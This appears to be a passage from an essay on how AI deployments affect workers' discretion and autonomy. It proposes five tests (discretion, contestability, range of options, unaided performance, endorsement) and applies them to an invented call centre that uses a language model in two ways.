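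The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times still matters, because a worker who thinks a tool saves her a fifth of her time may let it take over more of her decisions in return. If the saving isn't real, she has given up those decisions without gaining the time, and doesn't know it. Chatbot users who report that AI has given them more agency could be similarly misjudging their gains. The held-back tasks are harder to interpret. Refusing to work without a good tool is often sensible, but then it is difficult to measure what people can still do unaided.

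Managers may report gains they know to be false. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* draws on Enriquez's (2026) interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months. Many felt they had to show enthusiasm for AI to keep their jobs. Some pretended that AI had written an error-free draft when it had not produced a single usable version. Executives would then see good work and credit the software. The managers had more work and less time to do it, and couldn't say so without admitting that the rollout was failing.

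Enriquez describes an Amazon driver who, in 2019, received a route with no way in and no way out. He could ignore the route, deliver the parcel and get an automatic mark on his record, or he could obey it and never deliver. If he delivered, the company's data would record a completed delivery and a disobedient driver, but not that the parcel arrived because he used his own judgement instead of following the software.

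Enriquez does not explain how she found her interviewees, so nobody can tell how common such pretence is. But the masking argument assumes that employers measure output correctly, and these managers had good reason to prevent that.

### When workers keep the gain

Flat output can hide a gain in workers' discretion. Merola and colleagues describe a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, about half of whom used generative AI at work. The users saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, or about 18 minutes in an eight-hour day. But those who saved more time generally did not produce much more. They spent part of the saving on other tasks, and the share of their day spent on leisure at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. In Denmark, workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their hours, but researchers who checked official records found no effect on earnings or hours within two years.

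An employer who looked only at output might decide that the software had achieved nothing, even though it had given staff a few minutes a day to spend as they liked. Workers at the American technology company instead filled the time they saved with more work, possibly because people in a small, enthusiastic firm could see how much their colleagues were taking on.

This kind of slack gives workers real discretion over their pace, but it isn't secure. The Korean workers had it partly because nobody was counting the minutes. An employer who introduced activity monitoring could find the spare time and fill it. Output would then rise for the reason the masking argument gives, and the rise would look like a success for the AI software, even though the software had saved the time long before.

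Output and discretion can also rise together. In 2018, Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues published the results of an experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores in San Francisco and Chicago. Randomly chosen stores gave staff more regular shifts, steadier hours and an app for swapping shifts without going through a manager. Staff gained more say over their hours, and sales in those stores rose by a median of 7 per cent relative to the others. Some of these stores also had extra staff at busy times, so the regular hours and swaps don't account for all of the increase.

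Hosanagar and Ahn's study of story-writers supports the same conclusion, since those who helped plan the story took no longer than those who could only approve. A firm that assumes discretion slows work may never run the comparison that would show otherwise. The high strain that closely monitored employees report in European surveys would then have no benefit to offset it.

Finally, some workers accept less discretion for more pay and are glad they did. The picker's colleague, who gained $21.60 a week from the headset and the raise, is one of them. If he understood the offer and could have refused it, he has lost some discretion but no autonomy. An investigator who treated every loss of discretion as a hidden harm would misjudge his case.

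### Discretion over other people

Much of the case for discretion concerns people's power over their own work. But some workers also make decisions about other people, who may be better off when those workers have less discretion. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. A computer graded each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. People hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. The more often managers overruled its recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave.

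If managers had been using information that the test didn't capture, the people they hired against its recommendations should have stayed longer. The result suggests that managers were more often mistaken or biased. Requiring them to follow the test would have reduced their discretion and, by this measure, improved hiring. It might also have helped applicants rated green who lost a job to someone rated yellow because of a manager's hunch. But staying longer is mainly a sign of a good match for the employer, since a worker who leaves early may have found something better.

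Managers' judgement can improve output. In the Peruvian agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León also randomly varied whether a manager or an algorithm drew up each analyst's list of cases. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, which slightly more than cancelled the gain from the suggested dates. Here the software took decisions away from managers and output fell, so there was no output gain to hide their loss of autonomy. The analysts had no say in what was on their lists under either arrangement.

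## Applying the five tests to one deployment

Anyone running all five tests on a deployment must first decide what to compare it with and whose agency to examine. Either decision can change the verdict.

### Compared with what, and for whom

Suppose a hospital replaces a ward manager's handwritten rota with a scheduling program. The nurses are better off than before because they now learn their shifts three weeks ahead instead of one. But they have less say than they could have had, because the supplier also sells a version that lets nurses swap shifts among themselves. Comparing the program with the old rota shows how the change affected the nurses, but only a comparison with the best available design shows whether the hospital could have had the same benefit while giving them more say.

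Comparing the system with no system at all works for the woman who asked a chatbot about her brother, since she could have written the message alone. It works less well for the hospital, which needs a rota either way, because we would blame the program for limits that any rota has. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI agents that support one person over a long period, suggests comparing several designs at once. One agent might act directly, another might ask for confirmation first, and another might coach the person to think the matter through, while some people get no intervention.

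An AI system usually affects more people than those who work with it. An insurer's AI affects the reviewer who has 12 seconds for each claim, the claimant, and perhaps the other driver in the crash. An investigator can list these groups and apply the tests that make sense for each. The claimant has no skill to lose, but she needs a way to challenge a refusal. The results for each group should be kept separate, because averaging them could hide the reviewer's loss of discretion behind faster payouts for claimants.

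### Before the rollout and long after it

Some questions are easiest to settle before installing an AI system. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for choosing whether an AI should do a task alone, advise a person who decides, or work back and forth with that person. The criteria include how much the task varies, how high the stakes are, whether workers enjoy the task and whether they need to keep the skill. The researchers advise against full automation when workers need to keep the skill. They tried the criteria on three scientific tasks, including genome annotation. The criteria help an employer choose a design, but they can't show how that design later affects people.

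For that, the investigator needs measurements from before and after the rollout, since people six months into a deployment may have forgotten how they used to work. The early measurements should include what people want from the system.

Researchers have randomised working conditions in real firms, although employers sometimes say this can't be done. *The Effect of Employee-Oriented Flexible Work on Mental Health*, a review, describes a trial with 865 employees and managers in a large American firm's IT division. Half got more control over when, where and how they worked, and burnout fell over the following year. The division had 56 work groups, according to *Psychosocial Workplace Factors and Healthcare Utilization*, and the researchers randomised whole groups. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* reports a Swedish trial that cut working hours by a quarter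 for 18 months in workplaces that included a call centre. Neither trial tested AI, but an employer who can randomise working hours can also randomise a software setting. Sturgeon and colleagues have called for randomised trials of AI behaviour that supports agency.

If a company insists on giving everyone the system, it can still randomly choose the order in which teams get it. The teams still waiting then serve as the comparison. This works only until the last team joins, so the first and last teams should start many months apart if the investigator wants to detect a slow loss of skill.

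Ding and colleagues recommend looking at three timescales. In a call centre, these might be a single suggestion on the screen, a customer's problem from first call to solution, and six months of work. An agent could freely reject any one suggestion and still find after six months that she no longer knows how to diagnose a fault.

### The instruments and their gaps

*Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* (Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues, 2024) presents the most direct measure of algorithmic management. Workers respond to 20 items about how far algorithms monitor them, set their goals, schedule them, rate their performance and determine their pay. In samples totalling 1,332 gig workers, those who reported more algorithmic management also reported less autonomy and less complex work. Their answers reflected both the practices actually in place and their personal impressions.

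Exposure is different from discretion, so the investigator also needs to measure what people decide. *The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ)* (Morgeson and Humphrey, 2006) introduced one such measure and validated it with 540 people in 243 jobs. The questionnaire has separate questions on autonomy over scheduling, decisions and methods. None of them depends on software, so people can answer them both before and after a rollout.

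Röttgen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management*, combined the two kinds of measure. They wrote an 11-item German alternative to the exposure questionnaire, based on the steps in carrying out an action, and gave it to 297 online microworkers, warehouse workers and couriers along with three autonomy questions from the Work Design Questionnaire. The more steps the software had taken over, the less autonomy people reported and the faster they had to work. The researchers had planned to measure goal setting and method planning separately, but merged them because people's answers to the two were so similar. An investigator who needs to know whether software took away the choice of task or the choice of method will therefore have to watch people work. The investigator can look for whether workers can depart from an algorithm's recommendations, which Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management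 and the Future of Human Work*, lists among the observable signs of autonomy.

The closest instrument for testing contestability is the Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023), a procedure that guides an employer through involving staff, assessing risks before deployment, reducing them and monitoring the results. It refers to the ten principles of *The Good Work Charter* (2018), which include autonomy, learning and taking part in decisions about working conditions. The Institute also encourages firms to set up a permanent forum where managers and workers' representatives can deal with complaints about a system, and acknowledges that its guidance does not specify how to choose a good technical auditor. A later version, *GWAIA* (Thomas, 2024), explains how to use the assessment in collective bargaining. Following the procedure will probably make a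 firm's system easier to contest, but the procedure does not measure what happens to people who refuse or appeal, so the investigator has to get that from pay records and past disputes.

The Capability Set for Work Questionnaire covers part of the range of options, but not what people could do if they left. It lists seven things people may value in a job, such as setting their own goals, developing their skills and earning a good income. For each, workers say how important it is to them, whether the job makes it possible, and whether they achieve it. *Emergency medical services personnel's work capability sets* counts something as a capability only if a worker says yes to all three. In that study, 80.7 per cent of ambulance and emergency staff thought it important to set their own goals, but only 39.1 per cent had the capability. *Measuring sustainable employability* found moderate correlations,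 of about 0.5, between 303 Dutch workers' scores on the questionnaire and how well they fitted their jobs.

No general instrument exists for measuring unaided performance, because a test for radiologists is useless for couriers. None exists for endorsement either. Most of the recent proposals for measuring agency in AI agents don't fill the gap, because they grade the software. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, would have raters check, for instance, whether an agent stays within its task and asks before deleting a file, but they have not yet applied their framework to any agent. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran theirs on ten models and 48,540 conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. But another AI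 played the user in every conversation, so the benchmark could not measure whether people became more or less capable or whether they endorsed the result. HumanAgencyBench has the same limitation.

The eight metrics proposed by Ding and colleagues come closest to the five tests. They include control over decisions, the power to correct the agent, understanding of the options, and performance after the support ends. Ding and colleagues designed them for someone with a personal AI agent, so "correction" mostly means correcting what the agent remembers or infers about its user. That wouldn't help a picker who wants to correct her employer's target.

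| Test | Closest instrument | What the investigator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Work Design Questionnaire, with an exposure questionnaire | Observation of which decisions the software took |
| Contestability | Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Records of what refusals and appeals led to |
| Range of options | Capability Set for Work Questionnaire | Options outside the job |
| Unaided performance | None for all jobs | A task test with the system off |
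| Endorsement | None | Interviews before and after, with the facts disclosed |

### One model, used in two ways

The following call centre and all its figures are invented. A broadband company has 240 agents in 24 teams of ten. It buys one language model and uses it in two ways. In eight teams, chosen at random, an agent can press a key to get a suggested diagnosis or reply, which she may ignore. In another eight, the model monitors every call, displays the next sentence to say and scores how closely the agent follows it. An agent whose weekly score falls below 90 out of 100 loses her bonus. The last eight teams keep the old software.

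The company randomises whole teams because teammates sit together and copy one another, but this makes the results less precise. If a tenth of the variation in results lies between teams, the 80 agents in each group provide only as much information as about 42 unrelated agents would (80 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1)).

The three groups were equal on every measure beforehand. Six months later, agents with the old software solve 5 problems an hour, while agents in the other two groups solve 5.7, or 14 per cent more.

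| Test | Measure | Old software | Help on request | Enforced scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Decisions the agent makes, out of ten that arise in most calls | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Contestability | Weekly pay lost by overriding the software on one call in five | £0 | £0 | £45 |
| Range of options | Capabilities at work, out of seven | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Unaided performance | Practice calls solved with all software off, out of 20 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
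| Endorsement | Agents who would keep their present system, once they know what it records and how the other teams work | 48% | 82% | 31% |

Help on request augments the agents. They solve more problems, an aim most of them accept, and have lost nothing on any test. The gain of one practice call could be due to chance, so the company shouldn't claim that the tool teaches people, but it can rule out a large loss of skill.

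The enforced scripts subordinate the agents, who now make one decision in ten and pay £45 a week if they insist on making more. Agents can appeal against a score, but supervisors changed two scores in 60 appeals. That would be reasonable if the other 58 scores had been right, so the investigator asks experienced listeners from another firm to score the same 60 calls. They think 21 of the scores were wrong.

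The scripts have raised output by 14 per cent compared with the old software, but output is no higher than it would be with help on request, which would leave agents five more decisions in every call. The company therefore can't defend the scripts by pointing to output. If the scripts had raised output by 20 per cent, the company would have faced a trade-off, and the tests alone could not have settled whether the extra 6 percentage points were worth the lost decisions.

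Results for customers are mixed. Those with a common fault get an answer slightly sooner from the scripted teams. Agents who can ask for help fix the problem for 70 per cent of customers with an unusual fault, compared with 52 per cent for agents who must follow the script. The script also reduces contestability for these customers, because they can no longer persuade the agent to try something else.

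### When the tests disagree

Twenty-five of the scripted agents (31 per cent) want to keep a system that does badly on the discretion and contestability tests. Many of them are new and were afraid of not knowing what to say. An investigator who needs one verdict could add up the scores, set a minimum for every test, or let one test overrule the rest.

A courier who chooses his own hours but cannot appeal if the company closes his account might score 6 out of 10 for discretion, 1 for contestability, 8 for range of options, 8 for unaided performance and 7 for endorsement. His total is 30, the same as that of a warehouse worker who scores 6 on every test and has a decent appeals panel. Adding the scores makes the two look equally well off, and it lets the company make up for the missing appeal by improving something else.

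Pallikala and Hariprasad's framework adds weighted scores into a total. Respect for the user's autonomy counts for 25 per cent, so an agent that scored zero on autonomy and full marks on everything else would get 7.5 out of 10. They ask raters to report the evidence alongside the score, which helps, but a buyer comparing products may look only at the total.

Adding up answers can also produce clear mistakes. *Sustainable employability and work engagement* scores the capability questionnaire by averaging all 21 answers, each from 1 to 5. Suppose two workers have no chance to set their own goals at work, so both answer 1 for possibility and 1 for achievement. One cares a great deal about setting her own goals, answers 5 for importance, and averages 2.3 on that item. The other hardly cares, answers 2, and averages 1.3. The worker who is missing something she values gets the better score. Neither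 has the capability under the rule that requires a yes to all three questions.

With a minimum of, say, 4 on every test, the courier's deployment fails, and the company can see that it must provide an appeal. No amount of flexibility will make up for the lack of one. Ding and colleagues say that in serious cases, good average performance should not compensate for severe failures in autonomy, consent, dependency or reversibility. But minimums multiply the effect of measurement error. If a sound deployment has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing each test, and the errors are independent, it will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Anyone who finds a narrow failure should therefore measure again before drawing a conclusion.

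If failing one particular test is enough to fail a deployment, the verdict depends on which test that is. The courier's deployment fails if it is contestability and passes if it is endorsement, because he is happy with the arrangement. Contestability is the better choice. The courier would lose his free hours if the company closed his account, so his 6 for discretion is less secure than it looks, and a working appeal would protect it. But choosing contestability would not help the woman with the chatbot, whose message to her brother may fail only on endorsement.

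The best rule seems to be to require a minimum level on each of the five tests, and to use adding up scores only to choose between designs that pass. The minimum for contestability should be strictest where people depend on the deployment for their income. It should be based on the outcomes of appeals, because the American union survey found that a right to dispute decisions was not by itself associated with more influence.

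The courier may object that he would rather choose his own hours than be able to appeal, and that nobody asked him. He doesn't have to give up one for the other, because a company can review a closed account without putting anyone on fixed shifts. If he did have to choose, his preference should count for a lot. A failed test also doesn't mean that anyone should shut the app down.

### Better at carrying out someone else's aims

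Setting a minimum for each test leaves open whether augmentation and subordination exclude each other. They could still be opposites or two ends of one scale. The hardest case for both views is a person who becomes much better at doing what somebody else wants.

A woman writes letters for a debt collection agency. She wrote 20 a day by herself. She now sends 200 with an AI system that looks up each debtor's history and drafts the text, and a larger share of the debtors pay. She edits every letter as she sees fit. The agency chooses the debtors, decides how hard to press them, and fires anyone who skips a file.

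This is augmentation by Irons and colleagues' definition, because the AI makes recommendations and a person is responsible for the decision. It probably fits Engelbart's definition too. But she is also subordinated, because the agency directs her work and she can't refuse any of it. Her decisions about wording don't change the purpose of the letters.

Whether the system augments her in the fuller sense depends on what she thinks of that purpose. If she believes people should pay what they owe, she accepts the aim and has become far better at pursuing it, so she is both augmented and subordinated. If she thinks most of the debts are unfair and stays for the wage, she is subordinated without being augmented, except to the extent that higher pay helps her do things she cares about. If she accepts the aim and can also hand back any file without penalty, she is augmented and not subordinated.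 She could send 200 letters a day in all three cases, so her output doesn't show which one applies.

Subordination doesn't always rule out augmentation, because people can accept an aim they have no power to refuse. A nurse under a tyrannical ward manager can still want her patients to recover, and would want it under any manager. The strongest objection is that such acceptance isn't real. The woman may have talked herself into approving of debt collection because she was stuck with it. That possibility makes acceptance harder to establish when people can't refuse. The agency could test it by offering her another post at the same pay. If she chose to go on writing letters, that would be good evidence that she had accepted the aim for her own reasons.

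Marx's inversion partly holds, because at any single step either the person or the system decides what happens next. But a job has many steps and a purpose, and a person can control one of these and have no power over another. The idea of a single scale fits less well, because it implies that the AI, by augmenting the letter-writer, must have made her less subordinated. But she has no more power to refuse a file than before, and she may have less if the system has made her easier to replace.

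Some of the 25 call-centre agents who want to keep the scripts are in her position. The scripts help them solve problems they want to solve, but the penalty stops them from solving those problems any other way. Agents can be helped and subordinated at the same time, so neither the company nor a union can use one as evidence against the other. The company could keep showing the scripts to agents who want them and stop docking the pay of those who don't.
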